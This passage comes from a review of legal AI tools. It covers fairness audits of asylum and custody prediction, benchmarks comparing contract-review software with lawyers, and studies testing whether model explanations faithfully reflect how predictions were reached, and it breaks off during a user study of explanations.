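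The methods give different results partly because they measure different things. Women can have a lower grant rate even if gender adds little to a model that already includes the claimant's country and the hearing date. An audit that reports only one method's results can therefore be misleading, but the difference in results alone doesn't show that the methods are useless.

The legal part of the argument is stronger. A refugee has to show a well-founded fear of persecution because of race, religion, nationality, political opinion or membership of a particular social group. A fairness measure would normally require a model to treat groups defined by these characteristics equally. But if people from one country face persecution and people from another don't, equal grant rates would suggest a problem. Barale and colleagues say that a disparity is unfair only when legitimate legal factors can't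 explain it.

In Zambrano's custody rulings, children went to live with their fathers in 22 percent of cases and with their mothers in 67 percent, a disparate impact ratio of 0.33. But a French judge can rule only on what the parties ask for, and some fathers don't ask for the child to live with them. When Zambrano removed the requests and the child's own preference from the data, the generalist's F1 score fell from 0.79 to 0.61. Measuring how much of the gap comes from the judges therefore requires knowing what each father asked for.

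Barale and colleagues add that a fair decision needs a fair procedure and proper reasons. If two judges reject a claim, one after weighing the evidence and the other after ignoring it, their decisions would be the same on every measure based on outcomes. Barale and colleagues propose that future datasets label the justifications in each decision, so that researchers can compare reasons as well as results.

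Their own experiment also supports claims about individual judges less strongly than later readers have assumed. They compared three judges who had rejected every claim with three who had high grant rates, and found that LGBTQIA+ claimants' success rate was 54 percentage points higher before the second group. Zambrano concludes from this that the result depends more on chance than on the merits. But the researchers chose the judges by their results, so a large gap was almost inevitable, and they suspected that the cases were not randomly assigned. On the full dataset, a model given only the judge's identity was right 73.2 percent of the time, while predicting rejection for every claim would have been right about 73 percent of the time.

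Zambrano also repeats their figure of 93.8 percent for the six judges as evidence that the model had learned the judges' habits. That figure is an F1 score; the model's accuracy on the test cases was 77 percent, slightly lower than its 79.1 percent on the full dataset.

### When prediction can expose inconsistent judging

*Machine Prediction of Appeal Success in US Asylum Courts* (2018) describes 492,903 US asylum decisions by 441 judges between 1981 and 2013, and states that each court assigned its cases to judges at random. Judges in the same court therefore received similar mixes of cases over time, so stronger claims can't explain why one judge granted asylum far more often than another.

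Suppose two judges in one court each decide 200 randomly assigned claims, and one grants 20 percent while the other grants 60 percent. Chance would almost never produce such a gap. At least 40 of every 100 claimants would get a different result depending on which judge heard them. This is good evidence of inconsistency, whatever the right grant rate is. But it can't show which judge is too strict or too lenient, or which claimants should have won.

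Two judges may each grant half of their claims but favour different kinds of claimant, an inconsistency that grant rates alone would not reveal. Researchers can detect it by training a model on each judge's decisions and comparing the models' predictions for the same cases. The result depends on the models' accuracy, so researchers must first show that each one predicts its own judge well on new cases.

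*Early Predictability of Asylum Court Decisions* (2017), by Dunn, Sagun and two co-authors, examined how predictable US asylum judges were on the day they received a case. Some were highly predictable because they almost always granted or almost always denied asylum. The judge and the applicant's nationality largely determined the forecast. If a model can predict a ruling before the judge has heard any evidence, the hearing may have made little difference. Barale and colleagues say outcome statistics overlook such procedural concerns, but a prediction model gives at least an indirect sign of this one.

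There can still be innocent explanations. If nearly all the applicants in a court come from one country at war, an attentive judge might grant almost every claim. Researchers can check for this by comparing judges who receive similar cases at random. Where they can't confirm random assignment, they should treat a gap as a reason to read the decisions. Ghezelbash, Dorostkar and Walsh (2022), in *A Data Driven Approach to Evaluating and Improving Judicial Decision-Making*, take roughly this position. They found that success rates in more than 6,700 Australian applications for court review of refugee decisions varied widely by judge. They say this is "not necessarily a matter for concern", but that it raises questions about the judges' decision-making.

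### What customers can test

All of these experiments used models that researchers built, not Pre/Dicta, Case Law Analytics or any other prediction product on sale, so a buyer can't infer from them that a particular product is biased or fair. The findings do give a buyer reasons to ask for error rates by group, and to be sceptical of a vendor who claims to have removed bias but doesn't show results from before and after the change.

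Customers of Case Law Analytics could run a small counterfactual test if the criteria they enter include the claimant's age or sex. They would enter the same case twice, changing only that criterion. Pre/Dicta's users enter only the case number of a filed case, so the company would be better placed to run this test and publish the result.

Error rates by group are harder for a customer to measure. The customer would need the tool's forecasts for hundreds of cases, the eventual rulings and reliable information about the people involved, which court records often lack. A vendor already has the forecasts and rulings, but it may have to collect the personal information before it can check for bias. Even then, its results would cover only people whose disputes ended in a ruling.

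## Tests of contract-review software against lawyers

Contract review is easier to test against people than outcome prediction is, because researchers can give lawyers and software the same contract and compare what they find. But lawyers have to write the correct answers themselves, since no court supplies them, and lawyers who read the same contract often mark different passages.

### The LawGeex trial

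LawGeex published the best-known comparison of this kind in February 2018, after two months of testing. Its software and 20 US-trained lawyers, some of whom had worked at Goldman Sachs, Cisco or large law firms, reviewed the same five non-disclosure agreements (NDAs), which oblige companies to keep information confidential. According to LawGeex's *Artificial Intelligence More Accurate Than Lawyers for Reviewing Contracts, New Study Reveals* (2018), the agreements had 153 paragraphs in total. They were real contracts from companies such as Cargill and Pacific Gas & Electric, each two to five pages long, according to the website Best Practice AI.

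A group of law professors and veteran lawyers drew up a list of 30 issues that might appear in a standard NDA. The lawyers being tested had four hours to mark where each issue occurred, choosing from a drop-down menu. Superlegal, a company LawGeex's founders started later, says they were told to set aside what they knew about an issue and follow the definitions provided.

| | LawGeex software | Lawyers |
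|---|---|---|
| Average score | 94% | 85% |
| Lowest and highest individual averages | one system | 67% and 94% (or 95%) |
| Best score on one NDA | 100% | 97% |
| Time for all five NDAs | 26 seconds | 92 minutes on average (51 to 156) |

The scores LawGeex called "accuracy" are F-measures, also known as F1 scores. Artificial Lawyer's *LawGeex Hits 94% Accuracy in NDA Review vs 85% for Human Lawyers* (2018) reprints the method, in which Christopher Ray, the lawyer who marked the tests, counted the issues each participant found, missed and misidentified. A reviewer who finds every issue but is wrong in 11 of every 100 flags scores 94 percent, as does one who raises no false alarms but misses 11 of every 100 issues. LawGeex's release gives only the combined score, so it doesn't show which kind of error the software made.

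Accounts differ on whether any lawyer beat the software. LawGeex's release reports that the best lawyer scored 94 percent, "matching the AI", while Legal Futures' *AI beats average legal mind but not best-performing lawyers* reports that two lawyers averaged 95 percent. The Legal Futures article also includes results missing from the release, such as one lawyer's score of 55 percent on a single NDA, so its reporter probably saw the detailed scores. Whichever account is right, a one-point difference on five short contracts is too small to rank the software above or below the best lawyers.

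### How good was the LawGeex test?

LawGeex had a commercial interest in the result, and one of the consulting academics, the computer scientist Yonatan Aumann, also advised the company. As precautions, LawGeex recruited lawyers with NDA experience, kept the five test agreements out of the software's training data and had Ray, an independent lawyer, administer the trial. ABA Journal's *AI software is more accurate, faster than attorneys when assessing NDAs* describes an earlier contest in London, in which CaseCrunch's software beat more than 100 lawyers at predicting the outcomes of insurance complaints. Critics said those lawyers lacked expertise in the subject and that the software had an unfair data advantage.

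Ray marked the participants against model answers that senior academic lawyers had completed, according to Legal Futures. The published accounts don't give how often those academics agreed with one another, which would show how much of the 15 points a lawyer lost came from mistakes and how much from reasonable disagreement. The instruction to follow LawGeex's definitions made the marking more consistent, but it probably also helped the software. LawGeex had trained it on tens of thousands of contracts to recognise the company's categories, while the lawyers had to use categories that weren't their own.

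The task was also narrow. Ken Adams, a specialist in contract drafting, points out in Adams Drafting's *Automated Review of Contracts* that one of the 30 issues was simply whether the NDA contained a no-soliciting clause. Such a clause may only bar a company from approaching the other side's employees, or it may also bar hiring those who apply on their own. A reviewer who has found the clause still has to work out what it prohibits and whether the client can accept that. The trial didn't test this judgment or the software's proposed edits.

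Adams also objects that the lawyers had only their experience and "native wit" to rely on, whereas a careful company would give reviewers a checklist. According to Superlegal, however, the lawyers had definitions and a menu of issues. Adams heads a division of LegalSifter, which competed with LawGeex at the time. His broader concern, that "Editorial expertise is the new black box", is more convincing, because a customer can't judge a tool's list of issues without knowing who wrote it and how good they were.

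Gillian Hadfield, a law professor who advised on the trial, argued that it understated the software's advantage because the lawyers could give the NDAs their full attention. In ordinary work, they might have read them while waiting for a plane. Her point about speed and fatigue is fair, though a busy lawyer can also ask a colleague or the client about an unclear clause.

LawGeex's release and the press coverage don't break the errors down by issue. A missed indemnity clause, which can make a company pay for the other side's losses, would matter far more than a missed choice of governing law, but the scoring counted every issue equally. The trial is good evidence that software in 2018 could find listed issues in short NDAs about as well as a very good lawyer. According to the study, however, the technology was not capable of being "used as a standalone tool".

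### What Kira's researchers found about lawyers' disagreements

Kira's researchers published more than LawGeex did about how annotators shape a tool. *A Dataset and an Examination of Identifying Passages for Due Diligence* (Roegiest, Hudek and McNulty, 2018) describes the company's training process at the time. An annotator marked about 20 documents, corrected the annotations with a senior lawyer, and then marked another 20 to 40 documents. After the first round of training, the annotator examined the model's false alarms and misses, refined the annotations and retrained the model. This usually continued until the model reached 85 percent precision and 90 percent recall. A senior lawyer then checked its output on documents held back from training.

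The targets were hard to meet because relevant sentences made up 0.01 to 0.7 percent of the text, depending on the topic. They were internal targets in 2018, so they aren't error rates for Litera's current product.

Kira also released more than 4,000 annotated documents, mostly credit agreements, to academics who signed a data agreement. This let outsiders repeat its experiments, as *Effectiveness of In-Context Learning for Due Diligence* (2025) did. But the company withheld its training data for assignment and change-of-control clauses because that data distinguished it from competitors. A change-of-control clause may let a customer or lender end a contract when someone buys the company, so it is one of the main things buyers look for before a merger. Outsiders could therefore check Kira's methods on loan covenants but not on assignment or change-of-control clauses.

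*Variations in Assessor Agreement in Due Diligence* (Roegiest and McNulty, 2019) later measured how far lawyers agree. Nine of Kira's in-house legal professionals searched 50 short contracts for five kinds of clause, and one of the paper's two authors reviewed the same contracts to provide a standard. Against that standard, the less experienced reviewers averaged 0.75 recall and 0.84 precision, while the more experienced averaged 0.71 and 0.82. Those averages correspond to F1 scores of roughly 0.79 and 0.76.

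These reviewers worked for the same company, had written definitions and mostly found the topics easy. The researchers also counted any overlap between two marked passages as agreement, even if one was much longer. Lawyers at different firms would probably agree less. If a vendor tests its tool against one lawyer's answers, a low score may therefore mean only that the tool's answers differ from that lawyer's as much as another competent lawyer's would.

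Roegiest and McNulty then trained a separate model on each reviewer's annotations and ran the models on 20 new contracts. The models' annotations differed from one another about as much as the reviewers' had. Two reviewers also read the new contracts, and the models trained on their annotations partly reproduced their judgments, with Cohen's kappa scores of 0.56 and 0.67, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

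Similar disagreement occurs outside Kira. Lawyers who checked law students' annotations for *MAUD* (2023), a public dataset of merger agreements, reported agreeing with them about 80 percent of the time, even though the students had received 70 to 100 hours of training. A test that reports 94 percent accuracy should therefore also include a second expert's score against the same answer key.

### Results from 2025 and 2026

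Vals AI, a US company that tests AI systems, published its first legal report in February 2025. Law firms supplied more than 500 work samples. According to LawNext's *Legal AI tools show promise in first of its kind benchmark study* (2025), the lawyers in the comparison group received the tasks as ordinary client requests and didn't know they were being tested. This improved on the LawGeex trial, in which the lawyers knew they were competing with software.

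Three of the seven tasks are close to contract review. Vals AI's *Harvey Assistant* (2025) gives these scores for Harvey, an AI product for law firms:

| Task | Harvey | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions about documents | 94.8% | 70.1% |
| Extracting data | 75.1% | 71.1% |
| Redlining | 65.0% | 79.7% |

Harvey's four-point lead in data extraction could be due to chance, since each score has a margin of error of about three points. The lawyers' lead in redlining was much larger. But these results are nearly two years old, so they can't show that lawyers redline better than current software.

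The published scores may also make the products on the market look better than they are, because vendors could withdraw after seeing their results. *Harvey and CoCounsel receive top scores* notes that Vals would make any withdrawal public. LexisNexis withdrew, saying that an upgrade had made the results out of date, according to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Publishes Results of First Legal AI Benchmark Study* (2025).

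Software also did well in a drafting test that LegalBenchmarks.ai published in September 2025. LawNext's *AI tools match or exceed human lawyers in contract drafting benchmark study* (2025) reports that human lawyers produced reliable first drafts 56.7 percent of the time. The best lawyer did so 70 percent of the time, and the best AI tool, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 73.3 percent. The test had 30 tasks, so Gemini's lead over the best lawyer was one task.

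The most direct comparison from 2026 is reported in BriefGlance's *Legal AI Showdown* (2026), which gives scores of 4.52 for Ivo, a specialised contract-review product, 4.56 for a human attorney and 3.50 for Claude for Word, a general assistant from Anthropic. BriefGlance calls the study independent, but its account reads like a press release. A single attorney is also a poor benchmark, given how much Kira's reviewers differed. LegalOn, another vendor, ran a much larger comparison of 11 models, with 3,282 head-to-head reviews against 21 guidelines. *LegalOn 2026 Contract Review Benchmark* (Melli, 2026) calls it a "definitive answer" about which product to trust, but Melli is a vice-president at LegalOn, so this is a vendor's claim.

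Blake (2026), in *Legal Tech AI Matches LPO Accuracy on Contract Review*, reports that GPT-4 matched outsourced legal reviewers at deciding whether a contract raised an issue, with an F-score of 0.87, but was worse at locating the relevant text. The test came from Onit, a legal-software vendor, and used a version of GPT-4 from November 2023, which was already old when the article appeared.

*Generative Gap Filling* (2026) tested six newer language models on 119 commercial contracts, nearly all from 2025 and 2026. The researchers hid a clause in each contract and asked the models to choose the original from four options. The models were right 87 percent of the time, with individual scores between 84 and 92 percent, compared with 25 percent for guessing. The test measures how well models infer what a contract is likely to contain, which is only part of reviewing it.

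On this evidence, the best contract-review tools of 2026 do routine work about as well as a competent lawyer and much faster. There is less evidence about redlining, or proposing edits to a contract, because no independent test from 2026 appears to have compared the latest models with a group of lawyers on that task.

### When the misses fall on unusual contracts

Suppose a company that is about to be bought has 40 contracts with a change-of-control clause. Thirty-six use standard wording and four use unusual wording. A tool finds all 36 standard clauses and two of the unusual ones. Its recall is 95 percent (38 of 40), but it misses half of the unusual clauses. A buyer who relies on it will overlook two contracts that the other party may be able to end.

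Overall recall also depends on the mix of contracts. If another company's contracts contain 20 standard clauses and 20 unusual ones, the same tool would find about 30 of the 40, and its recall would drop to 75 percent. A vendor that wants to report recall on unusual wording needs many examples, because finding two out of four is consistent with a true rate from about 15 to 85 percent.

Roegiest and colleagues give real examples of change-of-control wording that is hard to find. One management agreement lets the owner terminate if a named individual no longer controls the manager. This wording is in a long list that also includes failed drug tests, an uncured default and a felony conviction. A loan agreement forbids the borrower to "cease to be a wholly-owned Subsidiary" of its parent. Neither passage contains the phrase "change of control".

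Rare clauses cause a similar problem. Most-favoured-nation clauses promise a customer terms as good as anyone else's. In Roegiest and McNulty's experiment, models trained to find these clauses had an average recall of only 0.21 to 0.33. Their precision was 0.85 or higher, so a lawyer who checked only the flagged passages would have thought the models worked well. The researchers attribute the low recall to the small number of examples in the 50 contracts.

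Language models handle varied wording much better, but their errors still cluster. In *Generative Gap Filling*, 15 of the 119 contracts accounted for about three-quarters of the errors, and all six models failed on the same five. If each model had made its 13 percent of errors independently, the chance of all six failing on even one contract would have been less than one in a thousand. Checking the results with a second model may therefore help little on the contracts that most need checking. One licence in the study allowed the licensee to pass its rights to any third party without the licensor's consent. The researchers suggest that models combine what the contract says with expectations from standard contract wording, and such expectations would mislead a model about an unusually generous term.

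A tool can also wrongly report that a contract lacks a clause, which gives the lawyer no passage to check. *ContractEval* (2025) tested 19 language models on clause-level review and measured how often they made this error. Larger models did not always do better, and prompting models to reason made their answers more concise but less correct.

### Other languages and legal systems

Kira's early training data came mainly from public filings in the United States and Canada. Roegiest and colleagues acknowledge that this biased many of the company's models towards American and Canadian law. *CUAD* (2021), the public dataset behind ContractEval, also consists of contracts filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission. Its creators warn that these contracts are more complicated and more heavily negotiated than contracts in general. A high score on CUAD is therefore weak evidence that a tool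 will perform well on a short lease in Manitoba or a supply contract in Portuguese.

Scores in other languages can be much lower, although the tests are rarely comparable. *XLaw-JP-27B* (2026) gave models one clause from a Japanese model contract and asked them to list the client's risks and negotiation points and to revise the clause. The researchers scored each answer against three to six points from the official commentary. Claude Opus 5.5, an Anthropic model from 2026, covered 47.5 percent of the points, while models with downloadable weights covered 17 to 27 percent.

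Opus 5.5 had also extracted the checklist from the commentary and graded the answers, which may have raised its own score. No lawyers took the test, so the 47.5 percent score can't be compared with human performance. Listing every point in an expert commentary is also harder than finding a clause. Researchers would need to test equivalent contracts in Japanese and English to isolate the effect of language.

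Vals AI's second *VLAIR* tested legal research instead of contracts. Scores averaged 14 points lower on questions involving more than one jurisdiction's law, though ChatGPT showed no such drop and there were only 14 of these questions. Cross-border contracts raise similar difficulties, but this result doesn't measure how well software reviews them.

### Who decides what counts as a risk?

Fairness in outcome prediction usually concerns groups of claimants, but in contract review it mainly concerns the two sides of a deal, because a term that protects one side often burdens the other. For example, unlimited liability for late delivery protects the buyer but is a risk to the supplier.

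*AppSci-Bench* (2026) tests contract compliance by pairing each of 50 contracts with one of four policy profiles (risk-averse, vendor-standard, IP-protective and procurement-clean). The profile determines which rules apply, so the correct list of violations depends on the client's policy as well as the contract. A tool's F1 score measures how well it applies that policy, so a tool can score perfectly while enforcing a very one-sided policy.

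Contract-review software can properly favor the client's side when the client has chosen the playbook, just as a human lawyer would. This becomes a problem when the user has no playbook and the software supplies one, particularly if it labels its default preferences "risks" or "market standard". A small business may then accept a term because it looks neutral.

How common a term appears to be depends on whose contracts the vendor counted. Suppose a vendor collects 100 supply agreements, and in 80 of them a large buyer wrote the first draft and gave only itself the right to cancel at any time. Software that labels this right "market standard" for buyers has counted correctly, but it will mark a small supplier's request for the same right as unusual, and the buyer can cite the figure as a reason to refuse. Public filings are a likely source of this problem because they contain large companies'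 contracts. No published study appears to have measured whether commercial tools' "market standard" labels favour stronger parties.

People without legal training may also object to terms that lawyers regard as normal. *Towards Mitigating Perceived Unfairness in Contracts from a Non-Legal Stakeholder's Perspective* (2023) found that negotiators may overlook the views of people who aren't lawyers. The potential concerns it lists include one party's right to change or end the contract without the other's consent, indemnities, compulsory arbitration and the choice of law. A reviewer could flag such terms for both sides and state which side each one benefits, regardless of the playbook.

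In its comments on the LawGeex trial, the legal-technology blog Prism Legal suggests that simpler, more uniform NDAs might protect information as well as the varied ones now in use. They would also be cheaper to review, which would help small businesses most. Their fairness would depend on who drafts them. If software pushes contracts towards already common terms, those terms will be even more common in the next set of training data, and a one-sided clause could become harder to negotiate away.

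### Which side do language models favour?

The few experiments on whether language models favour one side of a contract have had them negotiate contracts rather than review them. *Adversarial Negotiation Dynamics in Generative Language Models* (2025) set eight small models against one another as buyers and sellers. Phi-3, a Microsoft model, won an unusually large number of judgements as a seller but the fewest of any model as a buyer. Llama-3-8B consistently did well as a buyer, Llama-2-7B did best as a seller, and Gemma-7B and Mistral-7B were more even. The models didn't share a bias towards one side, so a customer can't tell which side a tool favours just from knowing that it uses a language model.

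The language of the negotiation can also matter. In a buying and selling game in *The Language of Bargaining* (2026), GPT-4o gained a seller's advantage of 19.1 to 20.0 points in English and 13.3 to 16.5 in Gujarati. Both experiments used models that are now several generations old. Their results may also reflect bargaining skill rather than bias, since a model with no preference for sellers may still do badly as a buyer if it argues poorly.

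A more relevant experiment would give a review tool the same contract twice without a playbook, once for the buyer and once for the supplier. Lawyers who didn't know which client each review was for could then compare the risks it missed and the strength of its edits. No such test of a commercial product appears to have been published. Researchers could also leave out the client's identity and see which party the tool's review favors by default.

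Some developers are trying to build neutral reviewers. *LLM Agents in Law* (2026) describes Rawlsian Agents, a 2025 system that uses principles of fairness to evaluate and draft agreements between two parties. It is named after John Rawls, the philosopher who asked what rules people would choose if they didn't know their place in society. Such a system might suit a mediator or two small businesses sharing a draft, but a company that wants the best terms for itself has little reason to buy it.

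## Studies of whether explanations show how a prediction was reached

Many prediction and contract-review tools explain their results in some way. Contract-review tools highlight passages, for example, and Case Law Analytics ranks the criteria that counted most towards its forecast. An explanation is plausible if it convinces the reader, and faithful if it reports what drove the model's output. A lawyer can judge whether an explanation is plausible by reading it, but testing whether it is faithful requires experiments on the model. Controlled studies have so far found little evidence that explanations help people notice wrong predictions.

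### Models that people can read

The surest way to get a faithful explanation is to use a model simple enough to read. In a logistic regression with three numbers, like the invented one for motions to dismiss, the weights are the explanation, so there is no separate explanation to test. But a model this simple can't process the text of a complaint.

*Explanation in Hybrid, Two-Stage Models of Legal Prediction* (Branting, 2020) proposes a compromise in which machine learning first extracts facts from the text and a readable model then predicts the decision from those facts. Branting's example is disputes over internet domain names, in which a trademark owner has to show that the domain name is identical or confusingly similar to the mark. The system used a separate model to look for each of 46 facts, such as whether the name contains the whole trademark. Mumford and co-authors describe a similar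 design for cases on the right to a fair trial, in which a neural network decides which legal factors are present and explicit rules then determine the outcome.

The weak point is the extraction of facts, which still depends on models that people can't read. If the software wrongly finds that a domain name contains the trademark, the explanation can faithfully show how the prediction was reached and still rest on a false fact. Researchers can check for such errors by comparing the extracted facts with lawyers' reading of the documents. Some systems require the user to enter the facts instead. Medvedeva and McBride describe one for fair-trial cases whose questions only a judge can authoritatively answer, so the user has to supply part of the decision that the system is supposed to predict.

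### Dividing a prediction among its factors

For models that nobody can read, feature attribution gives each factor a share of the prediction. SHAP, a widely used method, calculates the shares as Shapley values, which come from game theory, where they divide a team's winnings among its members. Suppose a model makes these predictions for a claim:

| Experienced lawyer | Strong documents | Predicted chance of winning |
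|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0.40 |
| Yes | No | 0.60 |
| No | Yes | 0.55 |
| Yes | Yes | 0.70 |

The two factors together raise the prediction by 0.30. The method divides this rise between them by adding the factors one at a time, in every possible order, and averaging what each one contributes. The lawyer contributes 0.20 when added first (0.60 − 0.40) and 0.15 when added after the documents (0.70 − 0.55), so her share is 0.175. The documents contribute 0.15 when added first (0.55 − 0.40) and 0.10 when added after the lawyer (0.70 − 0.60), so their share is 0.125, which brings the total to 0.30.

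For n factors, the share of factor i is

φᵢ = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)],

where v(S) is the prediction when only the factors in the set S are present, and the sum covers every set S that leaves out i. The number of sets doubles with each added factor. With 50 criteria there are more than a quadrillion, so software usually estimates the shares.

The lawyer's share of 0.175 describes the model's behaviour, and the model would behave the same way even if lawyers made no difference to results. Suppose results depend only on the documents and on whether the client has a credible witness, which the model's data don't record. Among claims with weak documents, 70 percent of those with such a witness win and 30 percent of those without one, whoever the lawyer is. Experienced lawyers choose their cases, so three-quarters of their clients have a witness, compared with a quarter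 of other clients. Their clients then win 60 percent of the time (0.75 × 70 + 0.25 × 30) and other clients 40 percent, as in the table. For claims with strong documents, win rates of 77.5 percent with a witness and 47.5 percent without one produce the other two predictions. A client with weak documents and no witness still has only a 30 percent chance of winning after paying for the experienced lawyer.

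LIME, another common method, makes many slightly altered copies of a case, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple model to the results. The simple model is readable but only approximates the original. Branting warns that such after-the-fact explanations may mislead users about the basis of a decision and so raise due-process problems.

### Highlighted passages and deletion tests

Tools that take text as input usually show attribution by highlighting words. Some take the highlights from attention weights, numbers inside a neural network that control how much each word influences how the network processes the others. Others measure how the output responds to small changes in the text. *Paragraph-level Rationale Extraction through Regularization* (2021) describes models for European Court of Human Rights cases that select the important paragraphs as part of making the prediction,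 rather than afterwards.

Researchers delete text to test whether the passages highlighted as an explanation account for a model's prediction. *Legal Experts Disagree With Rationale Extraction Techniques* (Namazov, Koref and Habernal, 2026) uses two measures. Sufficiency is high if the model stays about as confident when it gets only the highlighted passages. Comprehensiveness is high if the model loses confidence when the researchers remove those passages. Both scores are relative to the model's output for a blank document.

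Suppose a model predicts a 0.80 chance of a violation from the full text and 0.50 from a blank page, a difference of 0.30. From the highlights alone it predicts 0.75, which is 0.25 above the blank page, so the sufficiency score is 0.25/0.30, or 0.83. With the highlights removed it predicts 0.56, which is 0.24 below the full text, so the comprehensiveness score is 0.24/0.30, or 0.80.

A drop in confidence or accuracy after deletion is weak evidence by itself, because removing almost any text can cause one. *Explainable Legal Case Matching via Inverse Optimal Transport-based Rationale Extraction* (2022), which tested software that matches similar cases, reports that accuracy fell dramatically without the passages the software had extracted as reasons. Interpreting that fall requires a comparison with deleting the same amount of text at random. In Namazov and colleagues' experiment, random passages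 scored 0.45 for comprehensiveness.

Deletion also leaves broken text unlike the model's training data, which may itself change the output. Researchers can retrain the model on the shortened texts, but then they are testing a different model. Namazov and colleagues tried both approaches and got different rankings of explanation methods. The method that did best on sufficiency and comprehensiveness was only moderately good after retraining, when plain attention weights did best. A vendor that calls its explanations faithful should therefore say which test it used.

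High faithfulness is also no guarantee of fairness, since faithfulness changed in the experiment by El Kacemi and colleagues while fairness did not.

### Counterfactuals, similar cases and written reasons

A counterfactual explanation describes a change to the case that would alter the prediction. Branting argues that people find these explanations useful because they want to know why their chances are so low or how to improve them. A domain-name complainant could learn, for instance, that she did not state in her claim that the domain name contains her trademark. Anyone with access to the tool can test the explanation by entering the changed case. But the explanation covers only that one change, and a change that improves the forecast may not help the real case. For example, hiring an experienced lawyer may raise a client's predicted chance of winning without raising the actual chance.

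A tool can also show past cases that resemble the new one, as Pre/Dicta now does. *Towards Explainability in Legal Outcome Prediction Models* (2024) presents a method that explains a model's predictions in terms of the precedents it relies on. Similarity alone doesn't show that a case influenced the prediction. To test for influence, a developer can remove the case from the training data, retrain the model and see whether the prediction changes. Retraining for every case would be slow, so researchers have developed ways to estimate the effect.

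Language models can explain their predictions in ordinary legal prose, which is the easiest kind of explanation to read. Readers may also be most likely to mistake it for an accurate account of how the model reached its prediction, since a model can write a convincing argument for a result it reached in some other way. To test the written reasons, a researcher can change a fact they rely on and check whether the prediction changes. She can also add a detail that shouldn't matter, such as the claimant's nationality in a contract dispute. If the prediction changes and the reasons don't mention nationality, they omit something that affected the prediction.

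### Comparing highlights with lawyers' reasons

Namazov and colleagues trained a model to classify judgments of the European Court of Human Rights as violations or non-violations, and it reached an F1 score of 0.77. They then used two methods to select passages that explain its predictions. MaRC searches for short passages that preserve the prediction on their own and whose removal weakens it. ISR tries several ways of scoring words and keeps the passages whose removal changes the prediction most.

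A legal expert read only the extracted passages for ten cases. For each case, the expert decided whether the passages supported the finding of a violation and whether they were enough to establish it.

| Method | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness | Cases that failed both of the expert's criteria |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 0.25 | 0.45 | not rated |
| ISR | 0.28 | 0.62 | 9 of 10 |
| MaRC | 0.61 | 0.78 | 7 of 10 |

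MaRC's high scores are less impressive than they look, because it selects passages for the same properties that the two measures reward. The expert complained mainly that the passages were incomprehensible. Many were fragments such as "stated that, based", and others were stray dates or clauses that broke off just before the important fact. A second expert, who marked the same cases by hand, chose whole paragraphs or long passages that told the story in order. These totalled 3,959 tokens (words or parts of words), compared with 5,183 for MaRC, and the first expert found them far more sufficient.

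The model may have relied only on these fragments, in which case a lawyer has good reason to distrust its predictions. Or it may have used the surrounding sentences too, and the extraction methods cut them off. The experiment can't distinguish between these explanations, and one expert's view of ten cases is a small sample. The result is still good evidence that a high score on deletion tests doesn't make an explanation usable.

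Namazov and colleagues also tested whether three language models could replace the expert. Llama 3.1 did best, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.40 (confidence interval 0.05 to 0.71) for agreement with the expert on whether the passages were sufficient. All three models are now old, and newer ones might agree with the expert more often.

*Pre-trained Language Models for the Legal Domain* (2022) compares models' attention with the text that five legal experts marked as important to the judgment in 56 Indian Supreme Court cases. InLegalBERT, a model with extra training on Indian legal text, matched the marks of four of the five experts more closely than its parent model did. This suggests that training on local law makes a model's attention more like a lawyer's. But the comparison measures only how plausible the attention looks to experts, because it doesn't test whether the words with high attention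 determined the prediction.

Even a faithful explanation can mislead if the model learned from wrong labels. Namazov and colleagues checked an older dataset from the European court and found that only 652 of the 3,549 non-violation labels in its training set were correct. Most of the wrong labels were on applications the court had declared inadmissible without ruling on whether the state had violated anyone's rights. If a model trained on these labels highlighted a missed deadline, the highlight might be faithful, but a lawyer would be wrong to read it as a reason why the state had respected the applicant's rights.

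### Vichara's explanations and the advocates who rated them

*Vichara* (Nair and Anish, 2026) describes a system that predicts and explains the outcomes of Indian appeals. The system uses a language model to break a case document into "decision points", each recording an issue, who decided it, the result and the reasons. It then summarises the present court's ruling, compares the summary with what the appellant wanted, and labels the appeal as granted or dismissed. Finally, the language model writes an explanation with sections for the facts, issues, law, reasoning and conclusion.

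The documents given to Vichara contain the court's ruling, so it identifies a stated result rather than forecasting one. Its best F1 score for this task was 81.5, on a set of 3,044 cases.

Three practising advocates with seven to eight years' experience rated 100 explanations, 25 from each of four language models. They also had the case document and the predicted outcome. They scored each explanation from 1 to 5 on how well it was written (clarity), how well it connected the facts and law to the predicted outcome (linking), and how useful it would be to a legal professional (usefulness).

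| Language model | Clarity | Linking | Usefulness | F1 on the 3,044 cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 4.57 | 4.96 | 4.37 | 81.5 |
| Mistral-7B | 4.11 | 4.44 | 3.85 | 69.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3.43 | 3.77 | 3.29 | 76.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 3.44 | 3.29 | 3.33 | 72.1 |

The advocates agreed with one another fairly well, so the ratings are reasonable evidence that GPT-4o mini wrote explanations that lawyers find clear and helpful. The ratings aren't evidence that the explanations are faithful, because Vichara fixes the outcome before giving it to the language model as one of the inputs for the explanation. The model could therefore write a well-linked argument for whichever outcome it received, including a wrong one. Mistral's explanations scored higher than Llama's on all three criteria, although Mistral's predictions were the least accurate of the four models.

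Nair and Anish also removed parts of the system to see what each contributed. Without the decision points, accuracy on a smaller set of 56 cases fell from about 80 to 72 percent. Decision points therefore matter to the predictions in general, but this doesn't show that the explanation for a particular case cites the ones that affected its prediction. To test that, the researchers could reverse one decision point at a time and check whether the prediction changed when the explanation implied it should.

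### Do explanations improve people's decisions?

The most relevant experiment for contract review is in *On Evaluating Explanation Utility for Human-AI Decision Making in NLP* (Hashemi Chaleshtori, Ghosal and colleagues, 2024). The participants worked in legal functions and had legal or administrative training. They had seven minutes to decide whether a non-disclosure agreement supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. They could look at a model's answer and its confidence, and they received feedback afterwards. One group also saw the words that had most influenced the model, and another saw the most influential training examples.

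| What participants could see | Correct when the model was right | Correct when the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model's answer and confidence | 84.2% | 26.9% |
| The same, with highlighted words | 87.0% | 14.8% |
| The same, with influential training examples | 86.3% | 15.4% |

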